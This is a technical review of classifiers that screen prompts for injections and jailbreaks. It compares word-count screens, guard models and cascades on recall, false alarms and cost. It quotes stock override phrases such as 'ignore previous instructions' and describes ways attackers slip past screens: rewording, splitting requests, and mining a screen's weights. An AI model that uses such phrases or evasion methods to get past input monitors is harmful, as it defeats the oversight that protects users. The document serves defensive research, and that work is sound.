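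Popular guard models can be just as uneven across data sets. Akinrele and Gowda ran LLM Guard's prompt-injection scanner, which uses a neural model from the security company Protect AI, without further training. Its macro-F1 was 0.72 on Qualifire and 0.45 on the injections and NotInject.

None of these word-count results comes from a naive Bayes classifier. Naive Bayes would probably score high and low on the same test sets, though its exact scores could be better or worse.

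### Which attacks the words give away

Long, repeated templates are the easiest attacks to catch. Suppose a jailbreak template has 20 words that are each twice as common in attacks as in harmless prompts. Together they give odds of 2²⁰, or about a million to one, that the prompt is an attack. If the attacker adds a ten-word request, with each word twice as common in harmless prompts, the odds are still about 1,000 to 1. The overcounting helps here because the template's words appear together every time. Such repetition probably explains much of the high recall that Shaheer and colleagues measured, and much of the 85% that logistic regression reached on the jailbreaks in Hawkins and colleagues' study.

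Stock phrases that tell a model to ignore its instructions are also good evidence of an attack, provided that ordinary users of the application rarely write them. They recur across collections, so they can stay useful on a new data set when most other cues don't. They are less reliable at strict thresholds, where the TF-IDF classifier missed most attacks even on the data set where override vocabulary was common.

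Direct harmful requests are much harder to detect. They need no override phrase or template, and their words depend on the subject, so word counts from requests about weapons are of little help in classifying a request about fraud. At a false-positive rate of 1% on HarmBench and Alpaca, the TF-IDF classifier caught 11% of the attacks, the embedding classifier 19% and RoBERTa 44%.

Injections that resemble normal work are similarly hard to detect. An instruction hidden in an e-mail may ask an assistant to forward a message or look up an account, as legitimate e-mails also do. The classifier on activations has more information than a word counter, but it caught only 71% of the samples in LLMail, a collection of e-mail injections, when Fomin held that collection out of training.

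Short attacks are hard for every method to catch. On short prompts with little context, DeBERTa, the best of Akinrele and Gowda's model families, caught 29% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. Naive Bayes needs several suspicious words to reach a high score. If a five-word attack contains one word that is 10 times as common in attacks as in harmless prompts, and four words that are equally common in both, its likelihood ratio is 10. When one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a prompt with that ratio still has odds of about 100 to 1 of being harmless.

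## Why harmless prompts are flagged

A word-count classifier often flags questions about attacks as if they were attacks, because people who study attacks or build defences against them use the same words as attackers. Word counts can't show whether a text gives a command or only quotes one. Developers' requests for help with a system prompt, the standing instructions for an application, can also be flagged because attackers write about system prompts too.

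### One question, word by word

In PIDS-Bench, Shire and Kim trained a logistic regression classifier on the TF-IDF weights of words and word pairs. One harmless prompt asks for an explanation of why "the phrase 'disregard your system prompt' is risky in a legal research tool". The classifier assigned it a 71.7% probability of being an attack (log odds of 0.93).

Shire and Kim list the learned weights of ten words, three of which appear in the question. The table shows an estimate of how much each of the three adds to the score, assuming that the question's 14 words of two or more letters and the 13 adjacent pairs they form all have the same TF-IDF weight.

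| Feature | Learned weight | Added to the score (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| tool | 5.88 | 1.13 |
| disregard | 5.18 | 1.00 |
| system | 5.11 | 0.98 |
| Everything else, with the constant | | −2.18 |
| Whole question | | 0.93 |

Without the three words' contributions, the score would be about −2.2, or a probability of 10%. "Tool" adds the most, though here it only refers to legal software. A tenth of the attacks in the benchmark hide instructions in tool calls, which may be why the word has that weight.

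Another user asks for help writing a system prompt to protect a legal research tool against role-hijacking. That request scores even higher, at 85.0%, although it quotes no attack.

Naive Bayes also has difficulty with harmless prompts that quote attacks. In the worked example, a question that quotes "ignore previous instructions" starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that it is an attack, and a few words like "why" and "explain" are unlikely to bring those odds down to even.

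### How PIDS-Bench tests for false alarms

Shire and Kim collected 1,472 hard-benign prompts, 872 of them from public collections: 664 from LMSYS-Chat-1M (a record of conversations with chatbots), 140 from OpenAssistant and 68 from Dolly. They selected these 872 by subject, such as security or prompt design, not by whether a detector had flagged them. Words like "disregard" and "instructions" appear in 22.7% of them.

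The other 600 prompts were written for the test, 75 in each of eight groups, including security education, guardrail design, technical documentation and fiction.

The first author checked the labels of 200 of the 1,472 prompts and judged 197 to be clearly harmless. A second person, who saw neither the first set of labels nor any detector's scores, agreed on 199 of the 200. Both belonged to the project, so the check was not fully independent. If 3 prompts in 200 have the wrong label, these errors account for at most 1.5 percentage points of a detector's false-positive rate.

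There are four more stress sets: disguised attacks, attacks balanced by type, texts from four specialist fields, and reformatted prompts. The reformatted prompts, both harmless and hostile, appear as a value in JSON (a common data format), inside surrounding text, or after a prefix that resembles a system prompt.

Shire and Kim trained three detectors on 27,093 prompts and ran four existing guard models without further training. They also wrote a set of keyword rules for comparison. The table gives F1 on the ordinary test set and the share of harmless prompts in the stress sets that each detector flagged. All the scored detectors used a threshold of 0.5.

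| Detector | F1, ordinary test | All hard-benign | From public collections | Written for the test | Reformatted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on TF-IDF | 0.966 | 40.9% | 46.2% | 33.2% | 79.2% |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 0.983 | 47.0% | 46.1% | 48.4% | 78.3% |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.988 | 38.3% | 31.4% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Protect AI | 0.904 | 21.6% | 8.3% | 41.0% | 45.3% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 80.4% | 82.5% | 77.3% | 100% |
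| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 15.2% | 10.2% | 22.3% | 33.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.569 | 18.0% | 23.7% | 9.7% | 22.2% |
| Keyword rules | 0.067 | 22.9% | – | – | – |

The keyword rules caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test and flagged none of its harmless prompts, but they flagged 22.9% of the hard-benign prompts. A developer who tested the rules only on ordinary traffic would see that they miss most attacks, but not that they also flag harmless prompts.

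The false-alarm rates of logistic regression and DeBERTa differ by only 2.6 points on the whole hard-benign set, although DeBERTa can use word order and needs far more computation. Much of the problem is therefore not specific to simple classifiers. DeBERTa did better than logistic regression on prompts from public collections and worse on prompts written for the test. Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard raised fewer false alarms but caught fewer than half of the attacks.

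Shire and Kim suspect that the neural models rely on the same vocabulary as logistic regression because those words predict the labels so well in training, but they haven't tested this. The Protect AI model suggests that the fault is avoidable, since it flagged only 8.3% of the prompts from public collections while catching 85.8% of the attacks in the ordinary test.

Large language models also raise false alarms when used as detectors. *BrowseSafe++* tested frontier models on web pages, and the one with the lowest false-positive rate, Claude Opus 5.5, still flagged 3.8% to 4.8% of harmless pages. Those pages weren't a security-themed stress set, so these rates aren't comparable with the ones in the table.

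### Commands, role play and formatting

Phrasing, as well as vocabulary, can trigger a flag. Among the prompts from public collections, DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of those with constructions such as "act as a" or "imagine you are", and 24.7% of the rest. Many people ask a chatbot to act as a tutor or an interviewer, so this pattern affects users with no interest in security.

Reformatting harmless prompts increased false alarms. DeBERTa flagged 72% of those inside JSON, 80% of those inside surrounding text and 92% of those with a prefix like a system prompt. Many would have caused false alarms anyway because they came from the hard-benign set, but the surrounding text seems to have raised scores too, as meaningless padding did for one of Protect AI's guards.

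Some of the false alarms may come from the way Shire and Kim built their training set. GPT-4o-mini rewrote every harmless training prompt, whereas the LMSYS prompts in the stress set are in the users' own words. The detectors may have learned to treat polished text as harmless, which would be another data-set shortcut. DeBERTa flagged 37.0% of the LMSYS prompts, 18.3% of those from OpenAssistant and 4.7% of those from Dolly, and LMSYS was the only one of the three that contributed no harmless examples to training. But unfamiliar text doesn't always cause false alarms, since logistic regression flagged none of 250 harmless medical texts from a source outside the training data.

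### What a higher threshold can do

Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1 on the three detectors they had trained. No threshold on any detector kept F1 on the ordinary test at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of the hard-benign prompts from public collections. The lowest false-positive rates on those prompts that met the F1 condition were 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for logistic regression and 27.7% for DistilBERT.

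Many of these mistakes are far from borderline. In one training run, DeBERTa gave 32.1% of all hard-benign prompts a score of 0.9 or higher. Recalibration doesn't help, because it leaves the prompts ranked in the same order.

A developer who will accept more missed attacks can flag fewer harmless prompts. When Shire and Kim chose the threshold using the hard-benign prompts themselves, DistilBERT could meet the 10% limit on the whole set, but it caught only 79% of attacks. That is a best case, because a real developer wouldn't have labels for those prompts.

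These rates don't predict how often a detector would block ordinary users. On the harmless prompts in the ordinary test, logistic regression had a false-positive rate of 5.1% and DeBERTa 1.2%. The benchmark also contains only single messages in English. Shire and Kim didn't test naive Bayes, which would probably make the same kind of mistake as logistic regression, perhaps more often because it overcounts words that occur together.

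### Trigger words

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, looked more narrowly at the effect of individual words. They ranked the words in a collection of attacks by frequency, did the same for a collection of harmless prompts, and compared each word's two ranks:

Δr(*w*) = rank in harmless prompts − rank in attacks

A word that ranks 50th in attacks and 5,000th in harmless prompts has a rank difference of 4,950. Naive Bayes makes a similar comparison with likelihood ratios, so the words at the top of this list are roughly those that a naive Bayes screen would count as evidence of an attack.

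GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise then removed words that had little to do with attacks, which left 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini wrote 113 harmless prompts with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three, and Li and Liu reviewed them. The resulting test set, NotInject, covers everyday questions, technical queries, fiction and several languages. In a typical case, a programmer would ask whether it is safe to ignore a warning.

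The table shows how existing guard models and InjecGuard, which Li and Liu trained, performed on attacks, on the harmless prompts in NotInject, and on other harmless prompts.

| Model | Attacks caught | Other harmless prompts flagged | NotInject flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 97.1% | 73.2% | 99.1% |
| deepset | 91.5% | 65.9% | 94.7% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 48.6% | 13.8% | 43.4% |
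| Lakera Guard | 53.2% | 9.1% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o | 79.1% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 28.3% | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| InjecGuard | 77.4% | 14.3% | 12.7% |

Prompt Guard's 99.1% false-positive rate on NotInject is weaker evidence of a trigger-word effect than it seems, because the model also flagged nearly three-quarters of the other harmless prompts. The effect is clearer for Protect AI's model, whose false-positive rate was three times as high on NotInject as on the other prompts. Its rate on NotInject rose from 24% for prompts with one trigger word to 54% for prompts with three.

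Newer guard models do much better on this test, although some still flag more harmless prompts as the number of trigger words increases. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the Granite guard's false-positive rate rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three, and Qwen3Guard's rose from 0% to 3.5%. A low false-positive rate on NotInject is useful only if the model also catches attacks, as Llama Guard 3's results show.

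### Writing harmless sentences around the trigger words

Li and Liu's remedy starts by feeding a trained detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged exposed a bias. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these tokens, and Li and Liu retrained the detector from scratch with the sentences added.

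The false-positive rate on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and the share of attacks caught rose from 76.0% to 77.4%. With 2,000 sentences, the false-positive rate fell to 7.4%, but the detector caught only 71.1% of attacks.

GPT-4o-mini wrote both the added sentences and NotInject from the same kind of instructions, so the test favours the remedy. On difficult harmless prompts from a separate benchmark by the company Lakera, the false alarm rate fell only from 12.1% to 8.9%.

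Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) published the work at a conference under a new title, *PIGuard*, and renamed the detector to match. Mozilla AI later tested the detector against other open guard models in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* On injections in e-mails it had a recall of 0.96 and a precision of 0.79, and it was the only model to do well on both e-mails and tables. With roughly equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, those figures imply that it flagged about a quarter of the harmless ones.

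A developer can find the trigger words of a naive Bayes screen by sorting its weights. Adding harmless sentences that contain those words predictably weakens the screen against real attacks. In the worked example, suppose the developer adds 90 harmless sentences of 20 tokens, each containing "ignore", "previous" and "instructions" in unrelated places. Each word then occurs 99 times in harmless text, and its ratio falls from 10 to (100 / 15,000) / (100 / 16,800), or 1.12. The combined ratio for a real attack with all three words drops from 1,000 to 1 to about 1.4 to 1.

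A neural detector can compensate by learning from word order, and naive Bayes can do a little of this if it also counts word pairs. The pair "previous instructions" would remain rare in the added sentences and keep its high ratio. But people who quote attacks also use the pair, so its ratio falls too once the developer adds their questions to the training set.

### Whether the remedy transfers

Shire and Kim tested a similar remedy on DeBERTa and DistilBERT. They added 419 harmless prompts with security-related language, in the style of those written for the test, and retrained both models five times.

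| Detector | Hard-benign prompts | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Written for the test | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa | From public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | Written for the test | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| DistilBERT | From public collections | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The false alarms almost disappeared on prompts similar to the added ones. On prompts from public collections, DeBERTa's false alarm rate barely changed, and DistilBERT's improvement was within the variation between training runs. Increasing the number of added prompts from 100 to 419 made no consistent difference. A developer who tested only on prompts similar to the added ones would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

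Shire and Kim didn't apply the remedy to logistic regression, but Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) did in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*. They trained a logistic classifier on the TF-IDF weights of words and word pairs. It flagged 65.2% of NotInject, and 0.6% after they added NotInject examples to its training data. F1 on a separate collection of injections fell from 0.77 to 0.73. Word counts can evidently separate NotInject from attacks, but this is again the easy case, because the added examples and the test prompts came from the same collection.

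The source of the added examples probably matters more than their number. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) trained linear classifiers on a language model's internal activations. They paired attacks with the same conversations without the injection, and with harmless text in the same format as an injection. In applications that the training data covered, adding these matched examples cut the false alarm rate on harmless text formatted like an injection from 92–98% to 3–16%, depending on the model. False alarms stayed low in new applications, but the share of attacks caught depended on the model and the threshold. The same data also improved a text-only filter.

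The equivalent for a word-count screen is to collect harmless prompts from the application's users, including those the screen has wrongly flagged. Shire and Kim leave open whether examples matched to the public collections would have worked in their test.

Matched examples can't settle cases where the same words are harmless in one application and hostile in another. *AlignSentinel* (2026) points out that many detectors treat any instruction in a document as an attack, even one that fits the user's task. Its detector uses a language model's attention (the weights the model gives to other parts of the text) to compare the input with the system prompt or the user's request. A screen that reads only the input can't make that comparison.

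### Who gets blocked

Security staff who paste in suspicious messages, teachers who explain how attacks work, and developers who write system prompts get false alarms of this kind repeatedly. If 1% of an application's harmless prompts resembled the hard-benign set and the rest resembled the ordinary test, then at Shire and Kim's rates that 1% would account for 7% of logistic regression's false alarms and 24% of DeBERTa's. DeBERTa makes fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of its false alarms affects people who write about security.

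Harmless prompts from other professions can be flagged even when they don't mention attacks. The table shows results on 250 harmless texts and 250 attacks from each of four fields.

| Field | Logistic regression: harmless flagged | Attacks caught | DistilBERT: harmless flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0% | 98.8% | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| Law | 25.2% | 96.8% | 25.4% | 99.2% |
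| Finance | 1.2% | 99.6% | 1.0% | 100% |
| Code | 0.4% | 91.6% | 2.9% | 43.5% |

The harmless legal texts came from cases at the European Court of Human Rights, so the 25.2% rate applies more to a lawyer who pastes in a judgment than to one who types a short question. The classifier may flag these texts partly because some of its largest weights belong to common words such as "and" and "the", which court documents repeat often. DistilBERT's rate on legal texts varied widely between training runs.

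The overall false-positive rate can be low even when the screen often flags harmless prompts from one group of users. If lawyers send 2% of the harmless prompts and the screen flags a quarter of those, this adds only half a percentage point to the overall rate. Developers should therefore measure the rate separately for each kind of user they can identify.

They could then give some groups a higher threshold. Shire and Kim warn that tying the threshold to the form of the text might let attackers through, since anyone can add quotation marks or a JSON wrapper. Tying it to a verified account is harder to exploit, but the higher threshold should apply only to what the person types, because a security analyst's assistant may also read web pages that an attacker has written.

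## Cheap screens ahead of costlier models

A screen saves money by limiting how many prompts a guard model has to process. The saving depends mostly on the share of prompts that the screen forwards. The guard model cannot catch an attack that the screen fails to forward.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

Classifiers arranged in this way form a cascade. If the screen reads every prompt and sends only the flagged ones to the guard model, then

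average cost per prompt = cost of the screen + share of prompts sent on × cost of the guard model

In the application with one million prompts a day, 1,000 of them attacks, a screen with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 50,850 prompts. If the guard model costs 1,000 times as much per prompt as the screen, screening all the traffic costs as much as 1,000 guard-model calls, and checking the flagged prompts adds another 50,850 calls. Running the guard model on every prompt would take a million calls, so the cascade costs about a nineteenth as much.

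The screen accounts for only 2% of the cascade's cost, so making it more accurate would save more than making it cheaper. With the same recall and a false-positive rate of 1%, the screen would send 10,890 prompts to the guard model, and the cascade would cost about 1/84 as much as running the guard model on every prompt.

The 100 attacks that the screen misses never reach the guard model. If the guard model catches 95% of the other 900, the cascade catches 855 attacks, for an overall recall of 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. The cascade therefore misses 145 attacks a day, compared with the 50 that the guard model would miss on its own.

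The cascade saves about 10,000 guard-model calls for each of those 95 extra misses. If a call costs a hundredth of a cent, that is one dollar saved per missed attack. The cascade is then worthwhile only if the average missed attack does less than a dollar's worth of harm. That could be true, because most attacks that reach a well-defended model fail, but the saving alone doesn't justify a screen.

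A cascade also raises fewer false alarms, because it blocks a prompt only when both classifiers flag it. A guard model that flags 1% of harmless prompts would raise 9,990 false alarms a day on its own. If it flags 1% of the 49,950 harmless prompts that the screen sends to it, it would raise about 500.

### Blocking only the obvious attacks

A developer can also have the screen block prompts with very high scores and send everything else to the guard model. This setup misses no more attacks than the guard model would alone, because the guard model still checks every prompt that the screen doesn't block.

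Using the screen to block prompts before they reach the guard model saves few guard-model calls when attacks are rare. If the screen blocks half of the 1,000 daily attacks, it saves 500 calls a day, but running it costs as much as 1,000 calls, so the combination is slightly more expensive than the guard model alone. Any harmless prompt that the screen blocks is an extra false alarm, because it never reaches the guard model, which could have released it.

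A screen is more useful during a flood of automated attacks. Suppose a script sends another million prompts in one day, all variations on one template, which would double the guard model's work if there were no screen. A screen that blocks 99% of them leaves only 10,000 extra prompts for the guard model. A list of known texts would stop exact copies just as well, so the screen is worth adding only when the copies differ slightly. Naive Bayes suits this task because it scores familiar templates very high and is quick to update.

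### Two thresholds

A system can combine the two designs by passing prompts that score below a low threshold, blocking those above a high one, and sending the rest to the guard model.

In the same example, suppose the high threshold catches 400 attacks and blocks 100 harmless prompts. The guard model then checks 50,350 prompts and catches 475 of the 500 attacks among them. Overall recall rises from 85.5% to 87.5%, because the guard model can no longer miss any of the 400 most obvious attacks. The cost falls by only 1%, however, and the system blocks 100 harmless prompts a day, most of which the guard model would have released.

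Akinrele and Gowda tested a similar design that scored prompts with logistic regression on sentence embeddings, accepted the confident verdicts, and sent uncertain prompts to classifiers that used wording and hand-written rules. On HarmBench and Alpaca, the embedding classifier alone had a macro-F1 of 0.72 and caught 19% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. One version of the routing also had a macro-F1 of 0.72 but caught no attacks at the same false-positive rate. Another had a macro-F1 of 0.70 and caught 8%.

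The classifiers that received the uncertain prompts were probably too weak, since models based on wording and rules scored at most 0.59 on this test set on their own. Mixing scores from different models can also make the ranking of prompts less accurate. The second classifier has to be better than the screen on the prompts it receives, and a developer should measure the output of the whole cascade rather than of each part.

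Asking the user to confirm a doubtful prompt is a poor substitute for a guard model. Anthropic reports in its engineering post *How we contain Claude across products* that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as they saw more.

### Random audits

As with retraining, a developer needs a random sample of the passed prompts to find the attacks the screen misses. In the example, the screen passes 949,150 prompts a day, including 100 attacks. Sending a random 1% of these prompts to the guard model adds about 9,500 calls a day and raises the cascade's cost by 18%.

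The sample contains one missed attack a day on average, so the guard model would catch 28 or 29 in a month. That is enough to estimate roughly how many attacks the screen misses and to notice a sharp rise. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the guard model also flags about 95 harmless prompts a day in the sample. A developer who counted every flagged prompt as an attack would estimate that the screen misses about 9,600 attacks a day instead of 100. People therefore have to check the prompts that the audit flags.

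An audit does little to protect the application directly, because 99% of the missed attacks stay outside the sample. An overnight audit also can't recover data that an agent has already sent out. Anthropic prefers to inspect tool results before the agent reads them, because once a poisoned result has caused such a leak, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

### When both classifiers make the same mistakes

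The 85.5% figure assumes that the guard model catches the same share of the attacks the screen flags as of those the screen misses. The cascade's recall is 90% if the screen also misses all 50 attacks that the guard model misses, and 85% if the screen catches all 50. Shared misses therefore don't lower the recall of this kind of cascade, which can never exceed the screen's.

When the screen blocks only obvious attacks, the guard model has to catch the rest. This design works less well if the guard model depends on the same stock phrases as the screen, because it will then catch few of the reworded attacks that the screen passes.

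A guard model is less useful for releasing harmless prompts if it wrongly flags the same ones as the screen. The screen forwards the harmless prompts that most resemble attacks, so the guard model's false-positive rate on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to how many of them it will block. In Shire and Kim's benchmark, DeBERTa flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts and 38.3% of hard-benign ones. Of the 49,950 harmless prompts forwarded each day, DeBERTa would block about 600 if they resembled the ordinary ones and about 19,000 if they resembled the hard-benign set.

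A developer should therefore test the guard model on prompts that the screen has flagged. A guard model that works differently from the screen also helps, for instance one that compares a document with the user's request.

### Time and memory

*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small neural text encoders, compared them with logistic regression on the TF-IDF weights of words, word pairs and character n-grams. The average logistic regression classifier took up 2.3 MiB and needed 1.20 milliseconds per text on one processor thread. A full-size encoder took up 804 MiB and needed 132 milliseconds on eight threads, and a compressed version took up 358 MiB and needed 64 milliseconds. The measurements cover six different decision tasks, so they don't show how well such a classifier finds attacks.

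Naive Bayes with the same features should need about as much time and memory.

Sentence embeddings take much longer. In *Reflex-Guard* (2026), the embedding and logistic regression together took 37.97 milliseconds, of which the embedding took 35.27. With the rest of the software included, requests took 53 milliseconds on average, and one in a hundred took more than 325.

Simpler embeddings avoid most of this delay. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector for injections in e-mails. It uses FastText, a library that stores a ready-made vector for each word and word fragment. A support vector machine (SVM), another classifier that adds up feature weights, scores each short window of the text. On a laptop without a graphics processor, the detector took 0.90 milliseconds on average for an e-mail of 100 words, 2.89 for 500 words, and less than 10 for 2,000 words.

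Naive Bayes works better with word counts than with embeddings, however. *Enhancing Web Application Firewalls with Machine Learning for SQL Injection Detection* (2026) tested it on database attacks instead of prompts. Naive Bayes was 98.12% accurate on TF-IDF weights and 89.76% accurate on embeddings, while logistic regression on the same embeddings reached 99.76%. The study attributes the drop to correlations between the numbers in an embedding, which is consistent with the eight false alarms naive Bayes raised in the GitHub project.

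A probe, a linear classifier on the guarded model's activations, needs the least extra computation of the neural options. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, would take about 377,000 operations per token. Running the separate 4-billion-parameter version as a classifier would take about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many. But a probe works only after the guarded model has started to process the prompt, and it requires access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a model through an online interface usually doesn't have.

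### Accuracy against speed

*The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026), by the developer of a layered prompt filter called Parapet, compares a simple screen with a neural guard model on the same machine. The screen, a linear SVM trained on runs of three to five characters from 5,000 prompts, caught 96.0% of the attacks among 524 other prompts and took less than a millisecond per prompt. The neural model, the 22-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2, caught 44.4% and took a median of 49 milliseconds.

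The published percentages imply that the test set had 248 attacks and 276 harmless prompts. The SVM flagged 31 of the harmless ones, or 11%, and Prompt Guard 2 flagged 14, or 5%. A rate of 11% is far too high for blocking, but in a cascade nearly nine in ten harmless prompts would still never reach the guard model.

The test favours the SVM, because Corll trained it on data prepared the same way as the test set and used Prompt Guard 2 without further training. Still, the test shows a risk in using Prompt Guard 2 as the next layer, as Parapet does. A cascade that blocked only prompts flagged by both classifiers could not exceed Prompt Guard 2's recall of 44%, however good the SVM was.

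Careful preparation of the training data may matter more than the choice of classifier. Corll sorted prompts into cells by type of attack and language, and matched the attacks in each cell with harmless prompts of similar format, topic and length. In an earlier version with about 19,000 training prompts, F1 was 0.84 when all the data came from matched cells and 0.79 when none did. Corll also found that 18.6% of the unmatched baseline's evaluation examples overlapped with its training data, which would have inflated its score.

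In *JavelinGuard*, Datta and Rajasekar (2025) tested larger neural classifiers on 3,927 prompts. They compiled the test set themselves and work for the company that sells the classifiers. The table shows their results alongside the others that report both kinds of error, with the keyword rules as a lower limit.

| Classifier | Time per prompt | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Tested by |
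|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | – | 3.5% | 0% | Shire and Kim |
| Linear SVM on character n-grams | Under 1 ms | 96.0% | 11% | Corll |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters | 49 ms | 44.4% | 5% | Corll |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters | 18 ms | 57.3% | 1.0% | Datta and Rajasekar |
| Raudra, 416 million parameters | 39 ms | 91.3% | 1.9% | Datta and Rajasekar |
| GPT-4o | 801 ms | 70.0% | 0.4% | Datta and Rajasekar |

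Prompt Guard 2 appears twice, and its time differs almost threefold between the two tests. So only differences of about tenfold or more between studies are worth attention. The accuracy columns are even less comparable, because each study used its own attacks.

GPT-4o was by far the slowest and caught fewer attacks than Raudra. On 125 prompts from another benchmark, it missed 90% of the attacks, so a high price doesn't guarantee a good guard model. Better results are surely possible, since Datta and Rajasekar gave GPT-4o short, untuned instructions and it is no longer a recent model.

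These times suggest that the guard takes less than the assumed 1,000 times as long as the screen. GPT-4o took roughly 700 times as long as the TF-IDF classifier in *Sirius-Tiamat*, and a small neural guard takes perhaps 15 to 100 times as long. At a ratio of 100, the cascade in the example would take about a sixteenth as long as running the guard on everything, compared with a nineteenth at 1,000, so the exact ratio matters little. But a screen saves no time if it is nearly as slow as the guard, as when an embedding classifier that takes 38 milliseconds runs ahead of a guard model that takes 39.

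Average delay can be misleading. In the example, the screen takes 1.2 milliseconds and the guard model takes 801, and the average delay is about 42 milliseconds per prompt. But 95% of prompts are delayed only by the screen's 1.2 milliseconds, and the other 5% are delayed by the full 802. The longer delays disproportionately affect people who write about security.

### Anthropic's staged classifiers

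Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic describe a cascade in enough detail to check the formula. It targets jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a narrower purpose than a general prompt filter's. It evaluates the model's replies together with the prompts. Attackers had defeated separate filters for prompts and replies by scattering a request across harmless-looking pieces of text, or by making the model disguise its answer.

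The first design replaced the prompt filter and the reply filter with a single classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, that checked every exchange. This took 50% more compute. The second design was a cascade in which a smaller model reads every exchange and sends suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The smaller model uses about a third as much compute as the larger one.

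The formula gives average compute of 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 times the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. The smaller model accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share in the paper. The cascade saves a little over half, far less than in the example with a screen that uses a thousandth of the compute. Total compute fell by a factor of 5.4, but the newer classifier and more efficient software had already cut it by a factor of three.

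In the final version, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations replaced the smaller model. The probe uses almost no compute and sends about 5.5% of traffic on to the next stage, so the formula gives 0.055, about an eighth of the compute used before. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction.

| System | Relative cost | Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
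|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for each exchange | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Smaller model, then larger classifier | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The last refusal rate comes from a month of live traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, that the system scored but did not act on. Testers found five weaknesses in 569,000 attempts on one of the last two systems and one in 198,000 attempts on the other, which is too few to rank them. No tester found a jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions in the final version. Experts outside the paid testing programme did find such jailbreaks for the earlier cascade, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

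When the final system calls the larger classifier, it combines the probe's score with the classifier's, using weights of 0.55 and 0.45 respectively. In tests on jailbreak attempts, the rankings from two external classifiers agreed more with each other than the probe's ranking did with an external classifier's. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests, a weakness the larger classifier had to correct.

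A developer could combine a recalibrated naive Bayes score with a guard model's in the same way.

### Which systems use simple screens

Anthropic's probe is a simple linear classifier in a documented production system, but its features come from a large neural network. According to a brief description by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses a cascade, in which a fast classifier flags biology-related content and a second classifier that uses more compute checks what was flagged.

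With that design, the screen has to identify a topic, which is easier than recognising an attack. Word counts work well for this, and an attacker who wants a detailed answer about biology can't easily avoid all biological vocabulary, although a disguise or a metaphor can still hide the topic. The approach doesn't extend to prompt injection, because an injected instruction can concern any topic.

Corll's Parapet is the closest match to the screen discussed here. It normalises each request, scores it with the linear SVM, and can then run Prompt Guard 2, fixed rules and a check on earlier turns. Corll also cites PromptScreen, another layered filter, whose main component is a linear SVM on TF-IDF weights. In its engineering post, Anthropic says that a small, fast model can inspect tool results in its agent products, but doesn't specify the kind of model.

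None of these systems uses naive Bayes, though some developers may run naive Bayes filters without publishing anything about them. The evidence for naive Bayes is thin and comes from experiments such as those of Shaheer and colleagues, sinanw, and Nguyen and colleagues, two of which used neural features instead of word counts. The documented cases support simple linear screens in general, so a developer who cites them in favour of naive Bayes is relying on its similarity to other linear classifiers.

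### Reasons for and against a simple screen

Speed is the most obvious reason to use a simple screen. A delay of a millisecond is unnoticeable, so an application can scan every tool result and every window of a long document.

Corll considers the screen's independence from the protected model more important. A language model that judges prompts also follows instructions, so an attack may be able to make it return a favourable verdict. This can't happen with a table of word weights, which doesn't follow instructions. The table also gives the same prompt the same score every time, and a reviewer can see which features produced that score. Parapet builds the weights into the program, so there is no separate model server to maintain or attack.

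This independence doesn't make a simple screen harder to fool, because an attacker who can't argue with it can still reword the prompt. In a cascade, the attacker only has to get past the screen, because the guard model never reads prompts that the screen passes. If rewording cuts the screen's recall from 90% to 30%, the cascade's recall falls to 28.5%, even if the guard model still catches 95% of what it reads. The guard model alone would have caught 95%. This is the most serious objection to using a cascade to save money, and it is strongest where attackers can test their prompts.

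A small classifier can also help with privacy. At 2.3 MiB, it fits easily on a phone and can score prompts there without sending them to an outside filtering service. The benefit is smaller if the application then sends the prompt to a model in a data centre. Anyone who has the device can also extract the weights and look for words that lower the score.

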